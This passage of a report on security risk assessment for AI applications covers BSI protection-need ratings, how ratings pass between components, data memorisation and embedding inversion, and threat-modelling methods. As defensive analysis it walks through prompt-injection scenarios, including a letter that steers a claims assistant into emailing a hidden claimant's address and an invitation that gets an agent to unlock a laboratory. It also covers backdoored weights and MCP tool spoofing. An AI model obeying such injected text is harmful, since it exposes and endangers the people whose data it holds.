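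As an exception, Poretschkin and colleagues never allow a low rating for reliability, which is roughly whether the application gives correct results and copes with disturbed or unusual inputs. They argue that a low rating would mean that a malfunction causes no damage worth mentioning, not even lost earnings or a worse reputation. The quality of the application would then not matter at all, and in the extreme case its owner could replace it with a program that produces random outputs. They add that the application has to work to some minimum degree before anyone can sensibly assess the other dimensions.

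The argument about random outputs is insufficient. It shows that a useful application does at least some good, which its owner would lose if the outputs were random, but that loss may be tiny. Poretschkin and colleagues themselves mention a program that recognises handwriting and suggests how to complete a word. A wrong suggestion delays the writer by a second. If all suggestions were random, the writer would switch the program off and type the whole word. The damage would be negligible, and the "low" rating covers negligible damage as well as none.

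An application can have a low need for reliability and still need protection in other respects. Suppose a newspaper's website has a language model write personal horoscopes. Reliability matters very little here, because readers would hardly notice if the program reused old horoscopes at random. But readers enter their date of birth and, quite often, their worries about their marriage, and a leak of these entries could do serious harm. An attacker could do even more harm by getting the program to tell readers to stop taking their medication. Poretschkin and colleagues conclude that an application with a low need for reliability does not seem to require an assessment at all, but skipping the assessment here could leave both risks unnoticed.

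The catalogue's other reason, that the application must work before anyone can assess the rest, is stronger. A test for fairness means little if the outputs are noise. But this justifies checking basic functioning whatever the damage, and the catalogue could require that check without ruling out a low rating. The horoscope program is a reason to rate integrity separately from reliability in a security assessment.

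### An assistant with no fixed use

To use any of these scales, somebody has to know what the application is for. If a company gives all its employees a chatbot that can draft, summarise and calculate, and lets them decide what to use it for, the harm from a wrong answer depends on the use. An error in a birthday speech would do very little harm, but if an engineer has the chatbot convert the load figures for a crane, an error could kill somebody.

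If the assessor rates the worst conceivable use, every such chatbot has very high protection needs for every security goal, and the company has to protect birthday speeches as strictly as crane load calculations. Rating the typical use instead overlooks the crane calculations.

Shared services such as e-mail pose a similar problem, for which BSI has a solution. An IT department usually cannot offer a service for every possible protection need, so it announces the level for which the service is suitable. The information's owner then decides whether that level is enough for the business process or whether additional safeguards are needed. For the chatbot, the IT department might announce "high" for confidentiality and "normal" for integrity and availability. Employees could then use it for confidential drafts but not for crane loads.

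Few employees will know what "integrity: normal" means. The questionnaire by Poretschkin and colleagues asks where else people could use an application and where they should not. An organisation can turn the answers into plain rules for its staff, such as "Do not use the chatbot for calculations on which anyone's safety depends."

The arrangement works less well for a chatbot than for e-mail. BSI has the information owner decide for a whole business process. With a chatbot, each employee decides again with every question, and the text box accepts anything. The announced level describes only what the company permits, so the assessor has to ask employees what they do or look at a sample of the logs.

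The assessor can also rate the chatbot by what it can access and do, whatever its purpose. If it can search the personnel files and send e-mail, an attacker who hijacks it may be able to send those files to an outsider, even if the staff only use it for speeches. Its need for confidentiality is therefore at least as high as that of the most sensitive file it can open, and its need for integrity is at least as high as the most harmful action it can carry out requires. The assessor can compare these minimum ratings with the level the IT department has announced. If a chatbot that is suitable for normal integrity needs can also release payments, the company has to remove that permission or protect the chatbot better.

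### Damage to people outside the organisation

Much of BSI's table rates damage from the organisation's point of view. The financial row is based on what the organisation can bear, and the legal row covers penalties and liability. The rows on self-determination and physical injury cover harm to outsiders, but outsiders can also suffer in other ways.

Suppose a fertiliser company offers farmers a free app that advises them when to irrigate. An attacker feeds it false soil readings, and forty farms lose their harvest. The company has excluded liability in its terms of use. Nobody is injured, no personal data leaks, and the company's own work continues. Unless the press reports the attack, every row is rated normal, even though several farmers are bankrupt. The integrity rating therefore depends on press coverage and hardly at all on the damage.

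The other schemes take more account of outsiders. FIPS 199 includes harm to individuals as well as harm to the organisation. Poretschkin and colleagues first count property damage, bodily injury and non-material harm to users or others affected by the application, then add indirect losses, such as those an organisation suffers when its reputation is damaged.

BSI's table can also cover the farmers. Standard 200-2 suggests additional scenarios, including reduced services to third parties and effects on infrastructure outside the organisation's own. The organisation has to set limits for any scenario it adds. For the irrigation app, a seventh row might rate the protection need as normal if those affected can absorb the loss, high if the loss is considerable for them, and very high if it threatens someone's livelihood. The assessor has to measure the loss against the means of the person who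 bears it, because a loss that ruins a farm is negligible compared with a large company's revenue. The assessor should also note how many people would be affected, since a small loss for each of 100,000 people can add up to a large one.

A rating in the seventh row does not commit the fertiliser company to any particular expense, though the company may object that it would be paying to protect people to whom it owes nothing. The rating records the damage, and somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Without the seventh row, nobody would be asked to make that decision.

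Standard 200-2 also allows an organisation to remove rows. BSI considers the row on self-determination dispensable if the organisation's data protection staff already cover the subject. It also lets many organisations omit the row on physical injury, unless malfunctions could directly injure people, as in health care or manufacturing. An insurer does office work and has data protection staff, so it might well remove both rows and miss the danger to a claimant in hiding, which those rows would identify.

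### Whether two assessors reach the same rating

A scale is of limited use if the rating depends on who applies it. The closest available figures are for related judgements about AI, such as the severity of threats or the strength of controls, and they vary widely.

Raters agreed most closely in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that AI agents use to make payments. One rater scored the threats first. Eight other people from universities and industry practised on two examples, then scored the threats with the same instructions. For each threat they answered 21 narrow questions, 11 of them from a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and the researchers calculated the severity level from the answers. This level matched the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5 per cent. Any two raters agreed about 92 per cent of the time. That figure is not corrected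 for chance agreement, which will be common if most of the threats fall into the same level.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) does allow for chance. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of cases and were at most one level apart in 96.7 per cent, which means 18 and 29 of the 30 controls. The study also reports weighted kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

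κ = 1 − (Σ w·o) / (Σ w·e)

The sums run over all possible pairs of scores. Here o is the share of controls that received a given pair, e is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty for the disagreement. Kappa was 0.58 when the penalty was the distance between the two scores, and 0.73 when it was the square of that distance, which gives small disagreements relatively little weight.

A one-level disagreement is more serious on a scale for protection needs, because the scale has only two or three levels and the step from normal to high determines whether anyone analyses the threats in detail. If people assessing damage differed by one level as often as these two did, the depth of many assessments would depend on who rated the damage.

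*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports the worst agreement. Three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and did so consistently, because they held different views on what an AI should do in such situations. More practice with the scale would probably not have made them agree.

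Older evidence from IT security suggests that several raters are better than one. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts in seven groups each produced rankings for a security assessment. Individual rankings differed considerably, and agreement was much stronger in some groups than in others, but the combined rankings were more consistent.

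The studies differ in too many ways to show what causes good agreement. Still, the 92.5 per cent agreement came from narrow questions and a calculated result, and BSI's table can be used in the same way. After practising on an application that the organisation has already assessed, two people can separately rate each row of the table. The overall rating is then the rating of the worst row.

When two raters differ, their written reasons usually show why. Only one of them may know about the claimants in hiding, and they can settle that by talking. Or they may disagree about whether a farmer's loss should count at all, which is a question for management. If doubt remains, the higher rating is safer, because at worst the organisation does an analysis it didn't need.

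## How ratings pass between the parts of an AI system

The assessor rates the application first, and the components it relies on inherit the rating. In an AI application, these components include models, search indexes and tools as well as computers and rooms. The application comes first because an insurer, for example, can say what would happen if a claim file leaked, but can't say what would happen if "server 14" failed without knowing what runs on it.

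### The rules of IT-Grundschutz

BSI gives four rules for passing a rating on.

- *Maximum principle.* The most serious damage that could result from a component's failure sets its rating. A server that runs both the canteen menu and the payroll takes its rating from the payroll.
- *Dependencies.* If an important application B uses the results of a seemingly unimportant application A, then A takes over B's rating.
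- *Cumulative effect.* Several small losses that occur together can add up to a large one, and the component then rates higher than any application on it. In BSI's example, one server runs all the programs for recording customer data. Staff can work around the loss of one program, but if the server fails they lose all of them and may miss their deadlines.
- *Distribution effect.* A component can rate lower than the application if it carries only a minor part of it or if another component can take over. BSI's fictitious agency has one login server in Bonn and another in Berlin. The login service has a high need for availability, but the Bonn server rates normal because staff can log in through Berlin for up to 72 hours.

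An assessor can apply the first two rules almost mechanically, but the other two require judgement. In the 2017 version of its method, BSI adds that applying the distribution effect means making a decision that belongs to the later risk analysis, so the assessor should document such decisions carefully. The lower rating for Bonn, for example, assumes that the two servers will not fail together, which is a judgement about likelihood.

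### The maximum rule on a graph

The first two rules fit into one formula. For each security goal g, the assessor draws an arrow from part u to part v if a failure of that goal at v can cause a failure of it at u. Let d(u) be the rating u would have on its own. The rating of v after inheritance is then

N(v) = max { d(u) : u is v itself, or a chain of arrows leads from u to v }.

Suppose the insurer runs two AI applications on one model server. One is the claims assistant, which searches an index of claim files that a text recognition program fills from scanned letters. The other is a website chatbot that answers general questions, and customers expect it to work at night. The table gives ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order.

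| Part | Arrows to | Own rating | Rating after inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | Search index, model server | high, high, normal | high, high, normal |
| Website chatbot | Model server | normal, normal, high | normal, normal, high |
| Search index | Text recognition | normal, normal, normal | high, high, normal |
| Text recognition | None | normal, normal, normal | high, high, normal |
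| Model server | None | normal, normal, normal | high, high, high |

For the model server's availability, the formula takes the highest of the server's own rating (normal), the claims assistant's (normal) and the chatbot's (high), so the result is high. The server is therefore rated high for all three goals, although neither application is rated high for all three.

The text recognition program rates high for integrity because officers decide claims from the text it produces. It is easy to underrate, since a misread letter still exists on paper. An assessor who forgets the arrow from the index to this program will leave its rating at normal, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake. BSI's 2017 version warns of a similar gap in network plans, since the rating also passes to the network components that carry an application's data.

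### The American high-water mark

The US scheme takes the maximum twice. A system first receives, for each goal, the highest level of any type of information on it. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), usually cited as FIPS 200, then merges the three results into one impact level, the high-water mark:

impact level = max { confidentiality, integrity, availability }.

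A website chatbot that rates moderate for availability and low for confidentiality and integrity is therefore a moderate-impact system. The agency starts from the moderate baseline, which includes confidentiality controls that a chatbot with only public information hardly needs. IT-Grundschutz also derives an overall rating from the highest of the three, but BSI says the other two ratings can stay as they are.

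NIST merges the goals because they depend on one another, so compromising one usually ends up affecting the others. For example, an intruder who can change access rights can soon read the files. The argument is weaker for availability, because a chatbot that crashes under too many requests doesn't usually leak anything.

Agencies can partly undo the merger. NIST lets them downgrade controls that serve only one or two goals if the system's original rating for those goals was lower, a risk assessment supports the change, and the change does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. Of the 56 candidates on NIST's list, 39 serve only availability, ten only confidentiality and seven only integrity. Downgrading therefore helps least when availability alone has raised the level, as with the chatbot, because only the 17 confidentiality and integrity controls are then eligible.

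The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for US national security systems, keeps the three levels separate instead of using the high-water mark. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) does this to allocate controls more specifically and leave less to adjust later. Separate levels also suit AI applications better, because an application's components often inherit different ratings for different goals.

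### One gateway for thirty departments

Suppose thirty departments of a company send their requests to language models through one gateway, a server that checks who sent each request, forwards it and logs it. Every department has rated its applications normal for all three goals. The gateway is therefore also rated normal under the maximum principle.

The cumulative effect changes this for availability. The company from the previous section has revenue of €200 million and rates a loss of €400,000 or more as high. If a day without the gateway costs each of thirty departments €20,000, each loss is rated normal, but the total of €600,000 is rated high. The actual total may be higher still, because the departments may be counting on the same substitute. One department can borrow six people from a temp agency for a day, but thirty departments would need 180.

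BSI's rules for a virtualisation server, a machine that runs several virtual computers, also work well for the gateway. BSI expects the server's availability rating to usually rise from normal to high, but to return to normal if a second server can take over at short notice.

For confidentiality, BSI lets the rating pass on unchanged and asks the assessor to consider whether smaller losses add up. They might here, because questions from purchasing about a supplier, from the lawyers about merger law and from finance about a loan may each reveal little, but a thief with the whole log could infer that the company plans to buy the supplier. To limit what a single theft reveals, the company could shorten the log or keep a separate one for each department.

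BSI treats integrity like confidentiality, and thirty normal ratings do not always add up to a high one. If someone tampers with the gateway's standing instructions and thirty internal memos contain a wrong date as a result, the damage is still minor. The damage is greater if the altered instructions make the model favour one supplier, because thirty departments may then overpay the same fraudster.

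### Models that retain their training data

When a company trains a model further on its own records, the model may later reproduce some of them. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often this happens in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained four small models (about one to two billion parameters each) on data in which each of 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers appeared between one and 50 times. Then they gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether its output contained that address or number.

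Models reproduced far more of the values that were repeated often in the training data. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4 per cent of the values that appeared five times and 94.7 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the values that appeared ten times or fewer, but 61.7 per cent of those that appeared fifty times. In a check that used the same 50 values at every frequency, Gemma-2-2B reproduced none after one appearance and 98 per cent after fifty.

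A value that appears only once seems fairly safe from these attacks on these models. But a claimant's phone number may be on every letter in a file, and the most seriously injured claimants tend to have the thickest files.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that stopping training early, when the model does best on unseen data, removes much of the memorisation. It helps least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, which is how sensitive information usually appears. The damage rating depends on the worst such detail, so a low average rate of memorisation is weak grounds for a low rating.

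An assessor cannot easily show that a model will not leak a particular training record. Noor and colleagues tested three common scores for memorisation. Given one value that the model leaked and one that it did not, the best score ranked the leaked value higher only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model and every backup of its weights should therefore inherit the confidentiality rating of the most sensitive records in its training data.

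**Effect of private training on the rating**

Noor and colleagues also trained the models with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. They then recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. But the technique reduced LLaMA's accuracy on a test of logical inference from 79 to 47 per cent, where guessing would give about 33.

Differential privacy does not lower a model's confidentiality rating, because it only makes a successful attack less likely and the rating ignores likelihood. Noor and colleagues warn that extraction remains possible even when no cases have been observed. Their main experiment used ε = 5, at which the mathematical guarantee still allows one additional training example to make a given output up to e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, apart from a tiny remainder. The guarantee is weaker still for a phone number that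 appears in fifty examples.

The rating does fall if the insurer replaces names, numbers and other identifying details before training, provided it finds them all. Buying a base model that its developer trained privately does not lower the rating, because the privacy guarantee covers the developer's data and not the data a customer adds. VaultGemma-1B, one of the four models, was trained this way, and after ordinary further training it still reproduced 45.8 per cent of the values that appeared fifty times.

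### Search indexes that reveal their documents

The vectors in the claims assistant's index need the same confidentiality as the documents because an attacker can turn them back into text. To do so, the attacker trains a second model, which requires access to the program that produced the vectors.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried this on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Using vectors from the commercial model text-embedding-3-small, they exactly recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones, ignoring capitalisation and stray spaces.

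Claim letters are much longer, and the experiment did not measure how often sensitive details were recovered. But an attacker may need only the name and the diagnosis. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites a 2020 attack that recovered 50 to 70 per cent of a sentence's words. According to the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers can also make the reconstructed text more coherent by combining several related vectors.

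Disguising the vectors helps little. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an operator can add very little noise before the search stops working well. Multiplying all vectors by a secret number also fails, because an attacker can rescale them to a standard length. Only a separate index of public documents, such as published policy terms, can keep a rating of normal.

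### Agents and the actions they may take

Suppose an office agent books meeting rooms and unlocks doors for visitors. It reads only room bookings, which anyone in the company may see, so its data is rated normal for every security goal. But a visitor could hide an instruction in a meeting invitation and get the agent to unlock the laboratory at night. As with the staff chatbot, the most harmful action the agent can take sets its minimum integrity rating, which here depends on what a thief could do in the laboratory.

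The agent inherits the door system's high integrity rating, because a failure of integrity at the agent causes one at the doors. In the formula, an arrow therefore runs from the door system to the agent. An ordinary system diagram can mislead the assessor because it shows the agent using the door system. Someone who passed ratings along that line would let the door system inherit the agent's normal rating and leave the agent's own rating unchanged.

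Small permissions can also add up. Suppose a purchasing agent in the same €200 million company may spend at most €200 per order, with no limit on the number of orders. A single false order is trivial, but 2,000 of them would cost €400,000, the amount at which a loss is rated high. A daily limit of €5,000 would keep the loss in the normal range if someone reviews the orders each week. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an attacker who has taken over the agent can make it ignore a limit in its instructions.

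For agents, one goal can also determine the rating for another, as NIST's argument for the high-water mark suggests. The hijacked inbox assistant described earlier first lost integrity and then sent out a confidential price list. If an agent can read a file f and send messages outside the company, then

N_integrity(agent) ≥ N_confidentiality(f).

The assessor can add this as an extra arrow between the two goals, without raising availability as well.

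If outside text, such as a web page, can influence what an agent does, the formula gives it the agent's high rating, because a failure of integrity in the text can cause one at the agent. The company cannot protect a stranger's web page to that standard, so it has to prevent the page from triggering dangerous actions. For example, it can withdraw the dangerous permission whenever the agent has read outside text, or have a person approve each action that uses it. Approval only helps if that person can tell a proper request from a manipulated one.

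### Two endpoints with the same weights

A company may run the same model on two endpoints, separate servers that each answer requests, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each is down 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once only 0.01 per cent of the time. Each endpoint can then have a lower availability rating than the application, as with the login servers in Bonn and Berlin.

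The second endpoint does not protect integrity if both endpoints receive the same poisoned update. A backdoor in the new weights would make both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal it. The second endpoint also slightly weakens confidentiality, because a thief could copy the weights from either one.

Even the benefit for availability depends on how the company installs updates. If both endpoints load a faulty file at the same time, it can crash both. If the company updates one endpoint first and leaves the old version on the other for a week, staff can switch back quickly from a version that crashes, but they will switch back from a poisoned one only if they notice that something is wrong. The system that distributes the updates has no second copy, so it keeps the application's full rating for integrity.

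### Whether everything ends up high

One objection to the maximum principle is that it eventually rates everything high. A single sensitive application is enough to raise the rating of the model server, which raises the ratings of the room and the network, until the ratings no longer help anyone set priorities. BSI concedes that even a small amount of sensitive data can quickly raise the protection needs of other areas when systems are closely connected. AI applications make this worse because many share the same few models and because an assistant is more useful the more files it can search.

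If only a few applications on a computer have high protection needs, BSI advises the organisation to consider moving them to an isolated computer, which is easier and often cheaper to secure. For cloud platforms, it recommends physically separate areas for different protection needs and a safeguard against moving virtual machines between areas.

In the insurer's case, the website chatbot could get its own model server. The claims server would then rate high, high, normal and the chatbot's server normal, normal, high. There are still three high ratings in total, but they require different work. The chatbot's server needs spare capacity but no special protection against spies, and the claims server can be out of service for a day. Whether this saves money depends largely on the price of a second server, which can be considerable for a large model.

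Cutting permissions is often cheaper. If the office agent can unlock only the meeting rooms, its integrity rating falls at once without any purchase. Removing data is just as effective for an index, because the insurer can delete a file from it in minutes. A trained model is harder to correct, because the insurer can't simply delete one claimant from the weights and may have to retrain it without her file.

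None of this helps much if an assistant is meant to search everything. If a managing director wants one assistant for contracts, personnel files and the accounts, a failure of that assistant could expose all three. Its high rating under the maximum principle is then justified, and the company has to pay for the protection or accept an assistant that can search less.

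## Threats, attackers and likelihood

A high protection need means an organisation must look more closely, but it doesn't show where to spend money. If the leak of a claim file could lead to the death of a woman in hiding, the insurer still has to work out who might want her address, how that person could get it through the claims assistant, and how hard that would be. Security specialists call this threat modelling.

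In Standard 200-3, BSI (2017) divides risk analysis into four steps. The assessor first lists the threats, starting from 47 general ones and adding any that are specific to the application. Next, the assessor estimates how often each threat would occur and how much damage it would do, and reads the risk category from a matrix. The organisation then avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk, and finally updates its security plan. The first estimate covers only safeguards already installed or planned, and a second includes any additional ones. Comparing the two shows how much the additional safeguards reduce the risk.

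### One attack, step by step

Suppose the woman's violent former partner has a car insured with the same company. He can't log in to the claims assistant, but he can upload letters about his own claim. He hides an instruction in one of them: find the file under this name and send the address to this e-mail account. For the attack to work, three things must be true of the system:

- the text of his letter reaches the assistant when an officer asks about his claim,
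- the assistant can search files that this officer is not entitled to see,
- the assistant can send e-mail to an outside address without anyone's approval.

The assessor can check each of these and answer yes or no. If one answer is no, this route is closed, however determined the man is. If all three are yes, the rest depends on whether the model obeys the hidden instruction. Suppose it does so with probability p each time. If the man sends n letters and the attempts are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once is

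P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each letter has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 64 per cent. A model that resists 95 per cent of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can try again for the price of a stamp, and the insurer would do better to close one of the three openings.

Assessors rarely know who will attack, so they often group attackers by what they can access. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* uses three groups: people who can tamper with supplied software or models, people who can send requests to the application, and insiders with authorised access to data. For applications built on language models, it makes sense to add a fourth group for anyone who can write text that the model will later read, since such an attacker doesn't fit neatly into the other three.

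Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they combine tools and steps into an operation, rather than in technical skill. The sample contains only attackers Anthropic caught, so the most careful ones may be missing. Still, an assessor should not lower the likelihood merely because the former partner can't program.

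### MITRE ATLAS

An assessor who works without a list of known attacks will overlook some. Assessors therefore usually turn to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, and describes the techniques used to achieve each goal. It also links techniques to mitigations and illustrates them with case studies.

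ATLAS grows quickly, so an assessment should record which version it used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for autumn 2025, including new ones for attacks on agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, citing MITRE's change log, reports 84 techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies by November. Further versions have followed.

The catalogue also helps somewhat with estimating likelihood, because MITRE grades each technique by the evidence for it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Higher grades mean that someone has demonstrated it on a realistic system or used it in an actual incident. However, the grade describes the technique in general, and even an attack that criminals use every week is impossible against an application that lacks the conditions it requires.

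MITRE (2026), for example, mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to techniques in the ATLAS catalogue and drew the order in which attackers use them. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. In the insurer's case, sending e-mail to an outside address would be a chokepoint, because the man needs it however he words his letter.

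The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary, because teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. But teams can also treat ATLAS's 84 techniques as a mere checklist. They need ATT&CK as well, since a thief may steal an officer's password instead of attacking the AI. The two catalogues have begun to overlap, as version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

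### From assets to threats

The assessor still has to pick the entries that matter for a particular application. In asset-based threat modelling, the assessor draws a diagram of the application, lists its assets and looks up the known threats to each. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a tool that partly automates these steps.

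The user first names the most important asset and its main security goal, then draws the architecture from a set of 72 symbols for elements such as training data or a model. The tool identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up threats in material from ENISA, ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, a community guide to AI security. The user decides which threats are relevant, and the tool lists possible controls. As an optional last step, experts estimate the remaining losses.

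Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on a platform that collects clinical data and trains models on them. Four experts (two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science) first analysed the platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without security knowledge then analysed it with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. The seven rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, with an average of 62.

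The trial shows that laypeople can find threats in a good list, which is easier than thinking of them. The tool's collection held 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts', so a participant who accepted every threat would have missed none of the experts'. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users must still discard the less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones the participants kept. For an organisation with a limited budget, that number matters almost as much as how many relevant threats they found.

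They tried the last step with a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. For three kinds of loss, the experts estimated a range for the number of events in ten years and a range for the cost per event. For example, they expected zero to five incidents in which customers left, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. They were 90 per cent confident of these ranges. The tool drew 100,000 random combinations and calculated a loss of 1.8 million francs in the middle case and 2.7 million in the pessimistic case.

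These results look too high. The tool defines the pessimistic figure as a loss with about a one-in-five chance of being exceeded, yet that figure is higher than 2.5 million francs, the total for five events at the highest cost. If the experts were 90 per cent sure of both ranges, such a large total should be much rarer. An assessor who uses a simulation should check the results by hand in this way, because an amount calculated to the last franc looks more reliable than the guesses behind it.

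### Three ways to estimate how easily an attack succeeds

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) bases part of the likelihood on attacks that researchers have already tried. The system's owner completes a questionnaire about its model and data, what one chosen attacker can do, and how severe various failures would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. The method then takes success rates from a collection of published attacks, giving priority to those on similar systems.

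For each attack, it multiplies the answers about the attacker's opportunities to get a feasibility score, then rescales the logarithms of these scores so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible 0. With F for this rescaled feasibility, R for the success rate, and d and p for digital and physical versions of the attack, the likelihood is

L = 1 − (1 − F_d R_d)(1 − F_p R_p).

The risk score is 10 · L · I, with a maximum of 10, where I is the impact. (As printed, the formula for I would fall as the damage gets worse, although the accompanying text requires it to rise. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to correct this.)

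One of the six systems in the evaluation ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker poses as a buyer. The highest score, 5.98, went to an attack in which he submits variants of a review and watches which ones rise to the top. An attack that slows the system down scored 2.85. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning rated the method's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems, and the systems' owners also agreed with the rankings. But the specialists saw the results before they gave their ratings, and they agreed on the ratings as a group. They might have given lower ratings if they had first ranked the attacks themselves.

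Because of the rescaling, at least one attack always gets a feasibility of 1, even on a system where every attack is very difficult. Assessors can therefore use the scores to rank the attacks on one system, but not to judge whether the system is well protected or to compare it with another.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after the owner has trained the model to resist manipulated inputs. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after training, so a score of 6 and a rate of 30 per cent give 1.8. The old score already includes a success rate, so this counts success twice and overstates the benefit of the training. If a digital attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time before training, the new score should be 6 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.25.

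**Missing controls.** *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* uses fixed rules to infer how feasible an attack is from the defences that are missing. An assessor scores up to 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on files such as configurations and scan reports. A predefined table links these controls to the mitigations in ATLAS. A mitigation's strength is the lower of two scores, that of its weakest mandatory control and that of the strongest of the controls that can substitute for one another.

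For each technique, some mitigations are core, because they block the attack directly, and others are optional. The feasibility F is then

- 3 if any core mitigation is absent,
- 2 if none is absent, but a core mitigation scores only 1 or an optional one is absent,
- 1 if all core mitigations score at least 2, but one of them falls short of 3 or an optional one scores only 1,
- 0 if all core mitigations score 3 and all optional ones at least 2.

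Suppose access control and a query limit are both core defences against copying a model by querying it. A service with perfect access control but no query limit then gets a 3. The system's owner assigns an impact from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe), and the method multiplies F by this impact.

The researchers proved that stronger controls never raise the score. If s and s′ are two sets of control scores, then

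s ≤ s′ implies F(s′) ≤ F(s).

A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, checked all permitted combinations of scores for each of the 54 techniques and found none in which adding a control raises the likelihood. Since the impact stays the same, the risk score, which is the product of the two, can't rise either. This guarantee is useful because a manager who pays for a control and then sees the risk score go up will stop trusting the method. But the proof covers only the scoring rules, and in practice a control can create a new danger. For example, detailed logging helps to detect an attack, but the logs themselves can be stolen.

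In a trial on five open-source projects, the researchers could judge only 15 of the 62 controls from public files, and counted a control as absent if they found no evidence of it. They then recalculated the results as if eight controls had the highest score. The sum of the feasibility scores fell by 7 to 18 per cent, but each project still had at least one attack technique at the highest feasibility, because the eight controls did not include the missing core defence. The researchers also installed two controls, a list of software components and an automatic code scan, in copies of two projects. This made only one technique in each project less feasible.

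The table that links controls to mitigations mattered more than the controls themselves. When the researchers treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324, the worst possible sum, both before and after the improvements.

**Design documents.** When a technology is new, there may be no experiments or incidents to learn from, but its specifications can still be checked for weaknesses. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) searched the specifications of four protocols for twelve weaknesses, such as passwords that remain valid after an update. These protocols are sets of rules by which agents communicate with tools or with one another. The researchers rated likelihood by whether the protocol requires the relevant protection, makes it optional or leaves it out, and by how exposed the system usually is. They scored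 likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high.

Anbiaee and colleagues also tested one rating. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools but doesn't bind a tool's name to its provider. The researchers set up a genuine payment service and a malicious one that offered a tool with the same name, then had a client program request a payment 100 times under each of several conditions. When the program took the first tool on the list, it called the malicious tool every time if that tool was listed first and never if it was listed second. When the program compared descriptions and the attacker had copied the genuine tool's description, it had to choose at random and called the malicious tool 52 times.

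The test proves that the weakness exists. It also shows that a single likelihood rating for a protocol conveys little, because the failure rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on how the client program chose. An assessor should test the client program the organisation uses.

All these methods leave important decisions to people.

| Method | Source of the likelihood | Source of the damage | What people still decide |
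|---|---|---|---|
| ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues | Experts' estimates | Experts' estimates | Which of the listed threats are relevant, and every number in the simulation |
| FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues | The owner's answers and published success rates | The owner's answers | Which attacker to consider |
| Rules in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Weak or missing controls | The owner, but fixed at 2 in the trial | Which mitigations are core, and which controls can replace others |
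| Protocol ratings by Anbiaee and colleagues | Specifications | Written criteria for each level | Every rating |

None of the four methods derives the damage from the technical system, so the assessor can use the protection need to estimate it. In the rule-based method, the assessor could set the impact at 1 for a normal protection need, 2 for high and 3 for very high, using the rating for whichever security goal the technique violates. A technique that threatens only the claims assistant's availability would then get a lower impact score than one that exposes claim files.

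### Levels defined by the attacker

Some schemes leave damage out and define their levels by the attacker that the protection should stop. The best known comes from the US research organisation RAND, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels for companies that develop the most capable models:

- SL1 should stop amateurs,
- SL2 professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts,
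- SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders,
- SL4 routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations,
- SL5 the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

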